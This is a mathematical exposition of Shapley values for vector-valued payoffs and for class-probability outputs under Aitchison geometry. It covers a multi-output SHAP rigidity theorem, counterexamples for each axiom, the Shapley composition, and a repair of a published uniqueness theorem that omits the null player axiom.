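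Let the payoffs lie in a vector space $V$. The wording of the axioms stays the same, but shares are now vectors in $V$, and a null player gets the zero vector. The formula for dividends only adds and subtracts payoffs, so the dividends are also vectors in $V$, and $v=\sum_T d_Tu_T$ still holds.

The earlier argument also works in the game $w\,u_T$, where $w$ is any vector. Players outside $T$ get the zero vector, and the members of $T$ all get the same vector $a$. By efficiency, $|T|\,a=w$, so each member gets $w/|T|$. By additivity, the rule again splits each coalition's dividend equally among its members.

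The average over joining orders satisfies the four axioms for the same reasons as before, so it is the only rule that does. In the game $w\,u_T$, the vector $a$ could at first have been anything in $V$, but $|T|$ copies of it must add up to $w$, so $a = w/|T|$, which is a multiple of $w$.

For the bakery, the baker gets $(6,0)+(3,0)+(0,3)=(9,3)$, the driver gets $(3,0)$ and player 3 gets $(0,3)$. So the axioms do not allow player 3 any income.

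The proof does not use a basis of $V$, so the result does not depend on how we measure the outputs. For any linear map $L$, applying $L$ to all the payoffs and then taking the Shapley value gives the same shares as taking the Shapley value and then applying $L$. In particular, each coordinate of a share is the Shapley value of that coordinate of the game. A linear conversion to money is another example of such a map, so the partners can convert both outputs before or after dividing them. At a price of 1 per loaf, the bakery's total is worth 18. The Shapley value of the converted game is $(12,3,3)$, which is also what the three vector shares are worth.

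The dimension of $V$ does not matter either, so the result also covers payoffs that are continuous functions and supports the usual point-by-point calculation.

### The rigidity theorem

The question matters in machine learning because many models predict several quantities at once. SHAP, a popular method that Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, explains a prediction by treating the model's input features as players. A coalition's payoff is the expected prediction given only its features, minus the average prediction. When a model has several outputs, practitioners usually compute the Shapley value for each output separately.

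*Fair Feature Attribution for Multi-Output Prediction* (Biccari, Ibáñez de Opakua and colleagues, February 2026) proves that this practice follows from the axioms. By its rigidity theorem, if a rule for payoffs in $\mathbb{R}^m$ satisfies efficiency, symmetry, the null player axiom and additivity, then the $k$th coordinate of every share depends only on the $k$th coordinate of the payoffs, and the rule treats every coordinate the same way. Any method that lets one output affect the shares of another must therefore violate at least one of the four axioms.

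Their proof places a numerical unanimity game in a single coordinate $k$, so that the payoff is the unit vector $e_k$. The first three axioms then give each member of $T$ the vector $e_k/|T|$. Every game is a combination of such games, so each coordinate of the value depends only on the payoffs in that coordinate. Biccari and colleagues' additivity axiom also covers multiplication by real numbers, but the coordinate-free proof shows that sums are enough.

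The theorem follows easily from Shapley's, and related results already existed. Fragnelli and Pusillo (2020), in *Multiobjective Games for Detecting Abnormally Expressed Genes*, stated a uniqueness theorem for a class of games with several criteria and noted that its proof resembles the one for numerical payoffs. *Explaining a probabilistic prediction on the simplex with Shapley compositions* (2024) used vector-valued unanimity games to prove uniqueness for payoffs that are probability distributions. Forré and Jansma (2025), in *Möbius transforms and Shapley values for vector-valued functions*, covered vectors and more general payoffs, and let the coalitions form a directed graph instead of the full list of subsets.

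Forré and Jansma exclude mixing by assumption. Under their linearity axiom, for any numerical game $g$ and fixed vector $a$, the shares in the game $g\cdot a$ are the shares in $g$ multiplied by $a$. A rule that turned income into loaves would violate this axiom. Biccari and colleagues derive the same property from axioms that do not mention it, and they explicitly state the negative result about joint explanations.

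The theorem restricts the rule but not the game. If the food bank's publicity brought the baker and player 3 another 2 a day in income, that income would be part of $v(13)$, and player 3 would get 1 of it under the ordinary Shapley value.

Correlations between a model's inputs also affect the payoffs. Biccari and colleagues work out the shares for linear models with normally distributed inputs. Suppose there are two inputs with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation $\rho$, and the model's prediction is $x_1b$, where the vector $b$ has one entry for each output. The prediction doesn't depend on $x_2$, but someone who knows only $x_2$ expects $x_1$ to be $\rho x_2$, so the payoff of input 2 alone is $\rho x_2b$. Input 2 adds nothing once $x_1$ is known, so its share is $\tfrac12\rho x_2b$. The correlation changes how the payoff is divided between the inputs, but in any output where $b$ is zero,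 both shares are zero.

### Small changes in the payoffs

Biccari and colleagues also show that the shares are stable. A share is a weighted average of marginal contributions, so if no marginal contribution changes by more than $\delta$ in any output, no share does either. If no payoff changes by more than $\varepsilon$, a marginal contribution changes by at most $2\varepsilon$, and so does a share. With $n$ players, the bound on a share tightens to $(2-\tfrac1n)\varepsilon$, because the empty coalition's payoff is always zero. So if two models' predictions never differ by more than $\varepsilon$, their exact SHAP values differ by at most $2\varepsilon$.

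Biccari and colleagues compared one neural network that predicts age, sex and MetSCORE, an index of metabolic risk, with three networks that each predict one of these outputs. The data are 15,931 samples with 75 numerical inputs, mostly blood measurements, from which they removed strongly correlated inputs. After training, they ranked the inputs by average SHAP value for each output and compared the rankings from the joint and separate networks.

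| Output | Accuracy, joint network | Accuracy, separate network | Cosine similarity of importances | Rank correlation of importances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age ($R^2$) | 0.6206 | 0.6529 | 0.987 | 0.946 |
| MetSCORE ($R^2$) | 0.8123 | 0.8173 | 0.995 | 0.900 |
| Sex (share correct) | 0.9485 | 0.9498 | 0.974 | 0.864 |

Training took 89 seconds for the joint network and 249 seconds for the three separate ones. The joint network was slightly less accurate on all three outputs, with the largest loss on age. Biccari and colleagues suggest that the loss on age may be desirable, because the joint network may estimate biological age better than calendar age. The experiment has no independent measure of biological age, so we cannot distinguish this from an ordinary loss of accuracy.

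Sharing a network made little difference to which inputs mattered. This result does not bear on the rigidity theorem, since the SHAP values were computed separately for each output in both kinds of network. Biccari and colleagues attribute the close agreement to the stability bound, but the evidence for that is weak. The bound limits the absolute change in exact SHAP values, while the table compares the directions and rankings of approximate ones. Networks that predict the same quantity well from the same data may also agree for other reasons.

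### Which axiom keeps the outputs apart

Each of the four axioms is necessary for the theorem, because for each one there is a rule that violates only that axiom and mixes outputs. Some of the rules below trade loaves for income at a fixed price of 1.

| Rule | Baker | Driver | Player 3 | Axiom it violates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | (9, 3) | (3, 0) | (0, 3) | none |
| Equal loaves, paid for in income | (10, 2) | (1, 2) | (1, 2) | null player |
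| All loaves converted to income | (12, 0) | (3, 0) | (3, 0) | efficiency |
| One player buys the others' loaves | (6, 6) | (3, 0) | (3, 0) | symmetry |
| Equal split among non-null players | (4, 2) | (4, 2) | (4, 2) | additivity |

**Null player.** Suppose there are two players and player 1 alone produces $(1,0)$. Efficiency requires only that the shares add up to $(1,0)$, so player 1 could get $(1,-c)$ and player 2 could get $(0,c)$ for any number $c$. If $c>0$, player 2 gets credit for an output that nobody produced, and player 1 gets an equal negative amount of it.

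To find all the linear rules of this kind, we can repeat the argument that gave $n-1$ free numbers for numerical payoffs. In $w\,u_T$, with $t$ members in $T$, each outsider now gets $B_tw$, where $B_t$ is an $m\times m$ matrix. Comparing two coalitions that differ by one player shows, as before, that the matrix depends only on $t$. Each member of $T$ gets

$$\frac{w-(n-t)\,B_tw}{t}.$$

The $n-1$ free numbers have become $n-1$ free matrices. With three players and two outputs, that is eight numbers instead of two.

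The rule in the table starts from the Shapley value and then evens out the loaves. Players with more loaves than average sell the excess, and players with fewer buy the difference. If the payoff is $w=(x,y)$, an outsider gets $(-y/n,\,y/n)$. In the game $(0,6)\,u_{13}$, the driver is null but has to pay 2 for 2 loaves.

**Efficiency.** For any fixed matrix $M$, the rule that gives each player $M$ times their Shapley value is linear and symmetric, and gives null players nothing. In the table, $M$ turns $(x,y)$ into $(x+y,0)$. The shares add up to $(18,0)$, but the bakery produced $(12,6)$, so the players can receive them only if someone outside buys the loaves. More generally, the rule can use a different matrix $A_t$ for each coalition size $t$, so that each member of a coalition $T$ of size $t$ gets $A_tw$ in the game $w\,u_T$. Efficiency forces $A_t$ to be the identity matrix divided by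 $t$.

**Symmetry.** In $w\,u_T$, member $i$ can get $P_iw$, where the matrices $P_i$ of the members of $T$ add up to the identity. Each coalition can have a different set of matrices. In the table, the lowest-numbered member of each coalition buys the other members' shares of the loaves in its dividend. For the pair of the baker and player 3,

$$P_1(x,y)=\left(\tfrac{x-y}{2},\,y\right),\qquad P_3(x,y)=\left(\tfrac{x+y}{2},\,0\right).$$

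The 6 loaves therefore give the baker $(-3,6)$ and player 3 $(3,0)$. If the matrices are diagonal, the outputs do not mix, but each can be split unequally in its own way. For example, player 1 could take all the income from a joint dividend and player 3 all the loaves.

**Additivity.** The last rule divides $v(N)$ equally among the players who add something to at least one output. If the bakery produced only income, player 3 would be null and get nothing. Because player 3 adds to the loaves, the rule gives player 3 a third of the income as well as a third of the loaves.

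At the price of 1, every rule in the table except the equal split gives the three players shares worth 12, 3 and 3, so a partner who cared only about total worth would be indifferent among those rules. Biccari and colleagues mention efficiency after such a conversion as one possible replacement for vector efficiency, and it would permit many trades of this kind.

They mainly credit additivity, writing that it "ultimately forces output-wise separation". They also state that coupling becomes impossible once efficiency and additivity hold for vectors. That is too strong, because the rule that violates the null player axiom and the rule that violates symmetry are both efficient and additive, yet both mix outputs. The proof uses additivity to reduce every game to games of the form $w\,u_T$, but the other three axioms rule out mixing in those games.

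Efficiency and additivity are enough to rule out mixing outputs if we add a version of Weber's monotonicity condition, under which nobody may get a negative amount of any output in a game where adding members never lowers any output. In $c\,e_k\,u_T$ with $c>0$, the shares of each output other than $k$ are then non-negative and add up to zero, so they are all zero. Additivity extends this to negative $c$ and to all games. So any efficient, additive rule that mixes outputs gives someone a negative amount of an output in some game where every player's contributions are non-negative. Both of the efficient, additive rules in the table do this in the game $(0,6)\,u_{13}$, where the driver gets $-2$ of income under one and the baker gets $-3$ under the other.

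### Young's theorem for vectors

Marginality, the axiom in Young's theorem, requires that a player whose marginal contributions are the same in two games get the same share in both. This involves only equality, so it needs no order on vectors. Apart from these equalities, the proof, an induction on the number of non-zero dividends, uses only sums and division by whole numbers. The theorem therefore holds for vectors, and separation follows without assuming additivity.

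In the bakery, the driver gets $(3,0)$ as before. Player 3 now has the same marginal contributions as in $(0,6)\,u_{13}$, so player 3 gets $(0,3)$. That leaves $(9,3)$ for the baker.

Pintér has another proof, which connects each game to one where all players are interchangeable. The example has three players and numerical payoffs, in the order $1,2,3,12,13,23,123$:

$$v=(0,0,0,3,1,2,3),\quad w=(0,0,0,3,2,2,4),\quad z=(0,0,0,2,2,2,3).$$

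In $z$ all players are interchangeable, so each gets 1. Player 3 has the same marginal contributions in $w$ as in $z$, so player 3 also gets 1 in $w$. Players 1 and 2 are interchangeable in $w$ and share the remaining 3, so they get 1.5 each. Player 2 has the same marginal contributions in $v$ as in $w$, so player 2 gets 1.5 in $v$. The other shares in $v$ follow from similar chains.

Pintér constructs the next game in a chain by adding up marginal contributions, which works equally well for vectors. Pintér also uses the method on smaller classes of numerical games, including strictly monotone games, where Shapley's axioms allow more than one rule. That part does need an order on payoffs, because Pintér makes some payoffs large enough to keep the games in the chain within the class.

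Young's strong monotonicity also needs an order, since it concerns whether contributions and shares fall. Young described marginality, by contrast, as "a type of independence condition rather than a monotonicity condition", in a passage that *Coalitional Manipulations and Immunity of the Shapley Value* quotes. In machine learning, Lundberg and Lee used strong monotonicity under the name "consistency". They claimed that it makes the symmetry axiom unnecessary, but *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (van Batenburg, 2025) gives a counterexample. Paying each player their marginal contribution as they join in a fixed order is also efficient and strongly monotonic but not symmetric. Van Batenburg states consistency with $\ge$ for models with a single output, so extending it to several outputs requires first choosing an order on the output vectors.

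One way to order vectors is to call one at least as large as another if it is at least as large in every coordinate. Two vectors that are each at least as large as the other are then equal, so strong monotonicity implies marginality, and Young's theorem follows.

With this order, strong monotonicity and efficiency exclude mixing even without symmetry. Suppose we add $c\,e_k\,u_T$, with $c>0$, to a game. No marginal contribution falls, so by strong monotonicity nobody's share of any output falls. The totals of the other outputs stay the same, so by efficiency nobody's share of them rises either. Any change in output $k$ is a series of such additions and their reversals, so it never affects the shares of other outputs. Marginality and efficiency alone do not imply this, since the rule in which one player buys the others' loaves satisfies both.

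Strong monotonicity is a weaker axiom when vectors are compared by their total worth at fixed prices. Different vectors can be worth the same, so if a player's marginal contributions are the same in two games, the axiom requires only that the player's two shares have equal worth. The rule that evens out the loaves is efficient, symmetric and strongly monotonic in this sense, but it is not the Shapley value.

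### Games with several criteria

Game theorists call games with vector payoffs multicriteria or multiobjective games, and they often put an order on the payoffs. Fragnelli and Pusillo use such games to look for genes that indicate a disease. The players are genes, and each criterion is a way of deciding whether a gene's activity in a sample is abnormal. The payoff of a set of genes under a criterion is the fraction of diseased samples whose abnormal genes all belong to the set.

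In an example with three genes and three diseased samples, the abnormal genes under one criterion are gene 2 in the first sample, genes 1 and 3 in the second, and gene 3 in the third. The Shapley value divides each sample's third of the total equally among its abnormal genes, so genes 1, 2 and 3 get 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. Under the other criterion, each gene is the only abnormal one in a single sample, so each gets 1/3. Fragnelli and Pusillo define a gene's vector Shapley value as the list of its shares, one for each criterion, without combining them into a single ranking.

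The core is the set of divisions that no coalition has reason to reject, so defining it requires an order on payoffs. With numbers, a coalition has reason to reject a division if it could earn more by itself. For vectors, Fragnelli and Pusillo note that the ordinary inequality splits into two, which give two different cores. Borrero Molina, Hinojosa Ramos and Mármol Conde find that the core depends in a similar way on how payoffs are compared in games whose payoffs list the results in several scenarios. *Partially ordered cooperative games* (Puerto Albandoz, Fernández and Hinojosa Bergillos, 2008) extends both the core and the Shapley value to payoffs in any vector space with a partial order.

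In the bakery, whether a division is stable can depend on how coalitions compare vectors. The Shapley value gives every coalition at least as much of both outputs as it could produce alone, so no coalition has reason to reject it on any reasonable comparison. The equal split gives each player $(4,2)$, so the baker and the driver get $(8,4)$ between them, but they could produce $(12,0)$ without player 3. The equal split is therefore unstable if a division must give each coalition at least what it could produce of every output. Suppose instead that a coalition rejects a division only when leaving would give it no less of either output and more of at least one. The equal split is then stable, because the baker and the driver would lose 4 loaves by leaving and no other coalition has reason to leave either.

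## Payoffs that are probability distributions: the Shapley composition

The theorem for vectors needs payoffs that we can add, subtract and scale without leaving the payoff space. Probability distributions do not meet this requirement under ordinary arithmetic, because the difference between two different distributions has negative entries, but they do meet it under an addition that multiplies probabilities. In *Explaining a probabilistic prediction on the simplex with Shapley compositions*, Noé, Perelló-Nieto, Bonastre and Flach used that addition to define a Shapley value whose shares are probability distributions, and stated a uniqueness theorem for it. The definition is sound. The theorem is false as stated because its axioms leave out null players, but it is easy to repair.

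### Class probabilities

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into classes, and many classifiers give a probability for each class. For example, a classifier might take four measurements of an iris flower and output probabilities of 0.01, 0.83 and 0.16 for three species. With $D$ classes, the output is a list of $D$ probabilities that add up to 1.

With two classes, one probability determines the other, so the ordinary Shapley value is enough. With three, the possible distributions form a triangle, and at each corner one class has all the probability. With $D$ classes, they form a simplex, which has $D-1$ dimensions. The open simplex leaves out the boundary, where at least one class has probability zero.

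Neural networks usually produce points in the open simplex. They compute a score $z_k$ for each class and convert the scores with the softmax function,

$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1}+\dots+e^{z_D}},$$

which is always positive.

The usual way to explain such a prediction is to compute Shapley values for each class probability separately. *Shapley in Context* (2026), which explains models that classify financial text, takes this approach. To explain why a model gives one class a higher probability than another, it suggests using the difference between the two probabilities. Noé and colleagues object that this ignores the structure of the simplex, where the ratios between probabilities matter. A rise from 0.01 to 0.02 doubles a probability, while an equal rise from 0.50 to 0.51 increases it by only 2%.

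### Adding and scaling distributions

The statistician John Aitchison developed the alternative arithmetic for data that consist of proportions, such as the mineral content of rocks. In *Compositional Data Analysis*, he recalls that Karl Pearson warned in 1897 against computing ordinary correlations from proportions. The geologist Felix Chayes renewed the criticism around 1960. Proportions have a fixed total, so when one rises the others together must fall, and this biases the correlations downwards. In the 1980s Aitchison proposed working with logarithms of ratios, and it later became clear that the simplex has its own vector space structure.

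Write $\mathcal C$ for the operation that divides a list of positive numbers by its total. For two distributions $x$ and $y$ in the open simplex and a real number $a$, the two operations are

$$x\oplus y=\mathcal C(x_1y_1,\dots,x_Dy_D),\qquad a\odot x=\mathcal C(x_1^a,\dots,x_D^a).$$

Perturbation, $\oplus$, acts as addition, and powering, $\odot$, acts as multiplication by a number. The uniform distribution is the neutral element, since multiplying every probability by $1/D$ and renormalising changes nothing. To subtract $y$ from $x$, written $x\ominus y$, we divide each class's probability in $x$ by its probability in $y$ and renormalise.

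Common factors cancel, so distributions are easiest to write as proportions. The proportions 4:1:1 stand for $(\tfrac23,\tfrac16,\tfrac16)$, and the uniform distribution is 1:1:1. Perturbing 4:1:1 by 1:2:1 gives 4:2:1, and powering 4:1:1 by ½ gives 2:1:1.

Bayes's rule is also a perturbation, since it multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by the likelihood of the evidence under that hypothesis and then renormalises. A likelihood function is therefore a point on the same simplex as the distributions it updates. *The distribution of calibrated likelihood functions on the probability-likelihood Aitchison simplex* (2025) develops this idea.

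To see that these operations satisfy the rules of a vector space, take the centred log-ratios of a distribution:

$$\operatorname{clr}_k(x)=\ln x_k-\frac1D\sum_{j=1}^{D}\ln x_j .$$

The centred log-ratios of a distribution add up to zero. Conversely, any $D$ real numbers that add up to zero are the centred log-ratios of exactly one distribution, which we find by exponentiating the numbers and renormalising. Renormalising a distribution adds the same constant to all its logarithms, and subtracting the mean removes that constant. So perturbing two distributions adds their centred log-ratios, and raising a distribution to the power $a$ multiplies its centred log-ratios by $a$. The open simplex is therefore a copy of the $(D-1)$-dimensional space of lists of $D$ numbers that add up to zero.

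Lengths and angles come from the Aitchison inner product,

$$\langle x,y\rangle_A=\frac1{2D}\sum_{i=1}^{D}\sum_{j=1}^{D}\ln\frac{x_i}{x_j}\,\ln\frac{y_i}{y_j}=\sum_{k=1}^{D}\operatorname{clr}_k(x)\operatorname{clr}_k(y).$$

The norm of $x$ is $\sqrt{\langle x,x\rangle_A}$, and the Aitchison distance between $x$ and $y$ is the norm of $x\ominus y$. The course text *Lecture notes 11* compares this with ordinary distance on two pairs of percentages. The first pair is (5, 65, 30) and (10, 60, 30), and the second is (50, 20, 30) and (55, 15, 30). The ordinary distance is the same for both pairs, but the Aitchison distance is 0.60 for the first pair, in which one component doubles, and 0.28 for the second.

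Centred log-ratios use $D$ numbers to describe a space of dimension $D-1$. To use only as many numbers as there are dimensions, we choose $D-1$ distributions that have norm 1 and are perpendicular to each other, and take inner products with them. The results are isometric log-ratio coordinates. Noé and colleagues use these for three classes:

$$\tilde p_1=\frac1{\sqrt2}\ln\frac{p_1}{p_2},\qquad \tilde p_2=\sqrt{\tfrac23}\,\ln\frac{\sqrt{p_1p_2}}{p_3}.$$

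The first coordinate compares classes 1 and 2, and the second compares class 3 with the geometric mean of the other two. The uniform distribution lies at the origin. In these coordinates, perturbation is ordinary addition and Aitchison distance is ordinary distance. *Simplex-to-Euclidean Bijection for Conjugate and Calibrated Multiclass Gaussian Process Classification* (Williams, Tetali and colleagues, 2026) uses the same mapping for classification.

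The space has no boundary. Navas (2026), in *Estimators from Convex Geometries of the Simplex*, notes that its diameter is infinite, because a distribution with nearly all its probability on one class can lie arbitrarily far from the uniform one. Perturbing 98:1:1 by itself gives 9604:1:1, so moving from 98% to 99.98% on one class covers the same distance as moving from the uniform distribution to 98%. Distributions that contain a zero are not in the space, because the logarithm of zero is undefined.

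### The game and its shares

Noé and colleagues explain one prediction at a time. Their game is the one that SHAP uses, with $\ominus$ in place of ordinary subtraction. For a classifier $f$ and an input $x$ with $n$ features, a coalition $S$ of features has the payoff

$$v(S)=\mathbb E^A[f(X)\mid x_S]\ominus\mathbb E^A[f(X)].$$

$\mathbb E^A$ denotes an average taken in log-ratio coordinates and then converted back to a distribution, which is a normalised geometric mean. The base prediction $\mathbb E^A[f(X)]$ is this average over all inputs and need not be uniform, but the empty coalition's payoff is always the uniform distribution, the zero of this space.

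The Shapley composition is the average marginal contribution, computed with perturbation and powering:

$$\varphi_i(v)=\frac1{n!}\odot\bigoplus_{\pi}\bigl[v(P_i(\pi)\cup\{i\})\ominus v(P_i(\pi))\bigr].$$

Here $P_i(\pi)$ is again the set of players who come before $i$ in the order $\pi$. Perturbing the base prediction by every feature's share, in any sequence, gives the actual prediction.

Each share has the form of a probability distribution, but it describes a change to a forecast. A share of $(0.8,0.1,0.1)$ multiplies the odds of class 1 against each other class by 8. The resulting probabilities depend on the distribution the share acts on.

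A share also cannot distinguish evidence for one class from evidence against all the others. Aitchison gives the example of a planter that holds water, soil and seed in the proportions 3:2:1 in the evening and 6:2:1 in the morning. The change is 2:1:1. Rain may have doubled the water, or wind may have blown away half of the soil and seed, and the proportions would be the same in both cases.

For a network that uses softmax, we can compute the Shapley composition with existing algorithms. The centred log-ratios of the output are the scores $z_k$ minus their mean, so we can compute ordinary Shapley values for each score separately and then apply softmax to each feature's list of $D$ values to get its Shapley composition. Adding the same function of the input to every score leaves all the predictions unchanged, but it can change the Shapley values of the individual scores. It doesn't change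 the Shapley composition, because it adds the same constant to all $D$ of a feature's values and the final softmax cancels that constant.

### An example with two features

Suppose a classifier has three classes, two features and a uniform base prediction. If we know only feature 1, the expected prediction is 4:1:1. If we know only feature 2, it is 1:2:1. If we know both, the prediction is 16:2:1.

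Feature 1 contributes 4:1:1 when it comes first. When it comes second, it moves the prediction from 1:2:1 to 16:2:1, so its contribution is 16:1:1. The average of the two is their geometric mean, 8:1:1, or $(0.8,0.1,0.1)$. Feature 2 contributes 1:2:1 when it comes first and 4:2:1 when it comes second. Its average contribution is 2:2:1, or $(0.4,0.4,0.2)$. Multiplying 8:1:1 by 2:2:1 gives 16:2:1, as efficiency requires.

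| | Proportions | Log-ratio coordinates | Norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff of feature 1 alone | 4:1:1 | (0.98, 0.57) | 1.13 |
| Payoff of feature 2 alone | 1:2:1 | (−0.49, 0.28) | 0.57 |
| Payoff of both | 16:2:1 | (1.47, 1.41) | 2.04 |
| Share of feature 1 | 8:1:1 | (1.47, 0.85) | 1.70 |
| Share of feature 2 | 2:2:1 | (0.00, 0.57) | 0.57 |

As with any vector payoffs, we can compute each coordinate separately. In the first coordinate, feature 1 gets the average of 0.98 and $1.47+0.49=1.96$, which is 1.47.

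Feature 2 alone favours class 2, but its share favours classes 1 and 2 equally because of the dividend of the pair. This dividend is 16:2:1 divided by the product of the two single payoffs, which gives 4:1:1, so the features together favour class 1 more strongly than their separate effects would suggest. Each feature receives half of this dividend, 2:1:1, which for feature 2 exactly balances the lead of class 2 in its single payoff.

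Some common changes to a classifier have simple effects on the shares. If we remove class 3 and renormalise, the payoffs become 4:1, 1:2 and 16:2, and the shares become 8:1 and 2:2, so the ratio of class 1 to class 2 stays the same in each. If a class has become more common and we adjust for this by multiplying every prediction by the same class weights and renormalising, the base prediction changes by the same factors. The payoffs and shares therefore do not change, provided that we average over the same inputs. Dividing all of a network's scores by a constant, a common way to correct overconfidence, raises every ratio in the shares to the same power.

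### Reading a share

A share is a vector, so it has a length and a direction. Its length, or norm, measures how far the feature moves the prediction. To describe its direction, Noé and colleagues define a class-composition for each class, a distribution of norm 1 that gives the highest probability to that class and equal probability to all the others. The cosine of the angle between a share and a class-composition is 1 if the share points straight towards the class, −1 if it points straight away, and 0 if it is perpendicular.

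With three classes, the class-compositions point in directions 120 degrees apart. In the example, the share of feature 1 has cosines 1, −½ and −½ with the three class-compositions, so it is pure evidence for class 1. The share of feature 2 has cosines ½, ½ and −1, so it is pure evidence against class 3. The three cosines always add up to zero, because the class-compositions cancel when we perturb them together.

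Noé and colleagues apply the method to a versicolor flower from the Iris data set, a standard collection of measurements of three iris species. The classifier is a support vector machine, which draws boundaries between classes, with a further step that converts its decisions into probabilities. It gives the flower probabilities of 0.01 for setosa, 0.83 for versicolor and 0.16 for virginica.

The shares of the two petal measurements have norms 1.27 and 1.02, and those of the two sepal measurements have norms 0.36 and 0.28. The petal measurements do most to move the prediction from the base into the region where versicolor is the most likely species. A share of norm 1.27 that pointed straight at one class would multiply that class's odds against each of the others by about 4.7, and a share of norm 0.28 would multiply them by about 1.4. The norms add up to the distance between the base and the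 prediction only if all the shares point the same way. In the two-feature example they add up to 2.26, while the distance is 2.04.

Noé and colleagues compare this with the usual approach, which needs three charts for the same flower, one per species. Their method puts the base, the four shares and the prediction in a single plane. But $D$ classes need $D-1$ coordinates, so with five or more classes a two- or three-dimensional picture can't show everything. One can then choose coordinates that compare groups of classes, as the second coordinate above compares class 3 with classes 1 and 2. Each picture shows only some of the comparisons, but norms and cosines can be computed for any number of classes.

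Noé and colleagues point out that the method of Utkin and colleagues treats the output as a distribution but measures how far it moves with a statistical distance, and so loses the direction of the change. Franceschi and colleagues let the payoffs be random, so they can estimate how likely a feature is to flip the decision from one class to another, which the Shapley composition cannot do. The Shapley composition also requires every class to have a positive probability, which excludes classifiers that output exact zeros unless someone first adjusts their predictions.

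### The uniqueness theorem as stated

The main theoretical result of Noé and colleagues is that the Shapley composition is the only quantity with three properties:

- Linearity: $\varphi_i(\alpha\odot f\oplus\beta\odot g)=\alpha\odot\varphi_i(f)\oplus\beta\odot\varphi_i(g)$ for all classifiers $f,g$ and all numbers $\alpha,\beta$.
- Symmetry: if $v(S\cup\{i\})=v(S\cup\{j\})$ for every $S$ that contains neither $i$ nor $j$, then $\varphi_i=\varphi_j$.
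- Efficiency: $\varphi_1\oplus\dots\oplus\varphi_n=f(x)\ominus\mathbb E^A[f(X)]$.

Efficiency here concerns only the total, $v(N)$. The list has no null player axiom.

The proof follows Shapley's, with distributions in place of numbers. The game $w\,u_T$ now pays a distribution $w$ to every coalition containing $T$ and the uniform distribution to all others, and the formula for the dividends uses products and quotients of probabilities. The example is

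$$v=(4{:}1{:}1)\,u_1\oplus(1{:}2{:}1)\,u_2\oplus(4{:}1{:}1)\,u_{12}.$$

In the game $w\,u_T$, the proof assigns the neutral element to each player outside $T$ and $\tfrac1{|T|}\odot w$ to each member of $T$. Linearity then extends this to sums of such games. But assigning the neutral element to the players outside $T$ requires the null player axiom, as it does for numerical payoffs.

Equal division is again a counterexample. It gives every feature the share

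$$\varphi_i=\tfrac1n\odot\bigl(f(x)\ominus\mathbb E^A[f(X)]\bigr).$$

This is linear in $f$ because $\mathbb E^A$ is an ordinary average in log-ratio coordinates, and it has the other two properties as before. In the example, each feature gets the square root of 16:2:1, which is about 4:1.41:1, or $(0.62,0.22,0.16)$. These shares differ from the Shapley composition, so the theorem fails. In the game $(4{:}1{:}1)\,u_1$, equal division gives 2:1:1 to feature 2, although feature 2 never changes the prediction.

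For two features, another rule besides equal division has all three properties. It credits each feature with the effect the other has alone and splits the pair's dividend equally. In the example, this swaps the two features' shares, so feature 1 gets $(0.4,0.4,0.2)$ and feature 2 gets $(0.8,0.1,0.1)$.

With $n$ features and $D$ classes, the three properties leave $n-1$ matrices of size $(D-1)\times(D-1)$ free, by the earlier description of the rules for vector payoffs. For two features and three classes, this is a single $2\times2$ matrix. It can turn the difference between the two single payoffs into any distribution, so every way of splitting 16:2:1 between the two features comes from some rule with the three properties. The Iris example, with four features and three classes, has 12 free numbers.

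Noé and colleagues make the same omission when they introduce the ordinary Shapley value, which they also describe as the unique quantity with these three properties. The preprint and the conference paper both state the theorem for distributions in this form, and no correction seems to have appeared. The gap affects only the claim of uniqueness, not the formula, the Iris shares or the pictures, because the Shapley composition is well defined and has all three properties.

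### The repaired theorem

Adding the null player axiom is enough to complete the proof. A feature is null if learning its value never changes the expected prediction, whatever other features we already know. The axiom gives such a feature the uniform distribution, which leaves any prediction unchanged. The claim about players outside $T$ then holds, and the rest of the proof works as written.

Alternatively, we can keep three axioms and read "efficiency" as the carrier axiom, as Sobolev does. In $(4{:}1{:}1)\,u_1$, feature 1 alone is a carrier, so it must get all of 4:1:1, which leaves feature 2 with 1:1:1.

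The repaired theorem also follows from the uniqueness theorem for vectors, which Biccari and colleagues state with the null player axiom included. Log-ratio coordinates turn every game with payoffs in the open simplex into a game with payoffs in $\mathbb R^{D-1}$, and each axiom into the corresponding axiom for vectors. The vector theorem then gives exactly one rule, which translates back to the Shapley composition. The choice of coordinates makes no difference, since the Shapley value for vectors does not depend on the basis. Young's theorem carries over in the same way.

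Noé and colleagues state linearity for classifiers, but the proof applies it to games. The proof therefore requires that, for the given input and data, some classifier produces each of the games $w\,u_T$. Such classifiers always exist if the features are independent and each takes two values with positive probability. Suppose first that there is one feature, which takes the observed value with probability $q$. The prediction at the observed value must equal the coalition's payoff, and the prediction at the other value must make the average, with weights $q$ and $1-q$, equal to the neutral element. Since $q<1$, this equation always has a solution. With several features, the same step works for one feature after another. If some features determine others, fewer games arise, and some of the games used in the proof may be missing. Stating the axioms for all games avoids this problem.

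The rigidity theorem of Biccari and colleagues also applies here, so the Shapley composition treats each log-ratio coordinate separately. Its centred log-ratio for a class is the ordinary Shapley value of that class's centred log-ratio. Both the Shapley composition and the usual practice can therefore be computed class by class, but the usual practice adds and subtracts probabilities, while the Shapley composition adds and subtracts their log-ratios.

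## How the choice of addition on the simplex changes the answer

The repaired theorem shows that the Shapley composition is the only rule on the open simplex that satisfies the four axioms. The usual class-by-class practice also satisfies the four axioms, but gives different shares for the same prediction. This is possible because the two methods use different additions, and the requirements of efficiency and additivity depend on the addition.

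### Any one-to-one map supplies an addition

Let $X$ be a payoff space and $h$ a one-to-one map from $X$ onto a vector space $V$. To add two payoffs, we can move them to $V$, add them there and move the result back:

$$x\oplus_h y=h^{-1}\bigl(h(x)+h(y)\bigr),\qquad a\odot_h x=h^{-1}\bigl(a\,h(x)\bigr).$$

These operations make $X$ a vector space with $h^{-1}(0)$ as its zero. The four axioms then make sense for games with payoffs in $X$, and exactly one rule satisfies them:

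$$\varphi_i(v)=h^{-1}\bigl(\mathrm{Sh}_i(h\circ v)\bigr).$$

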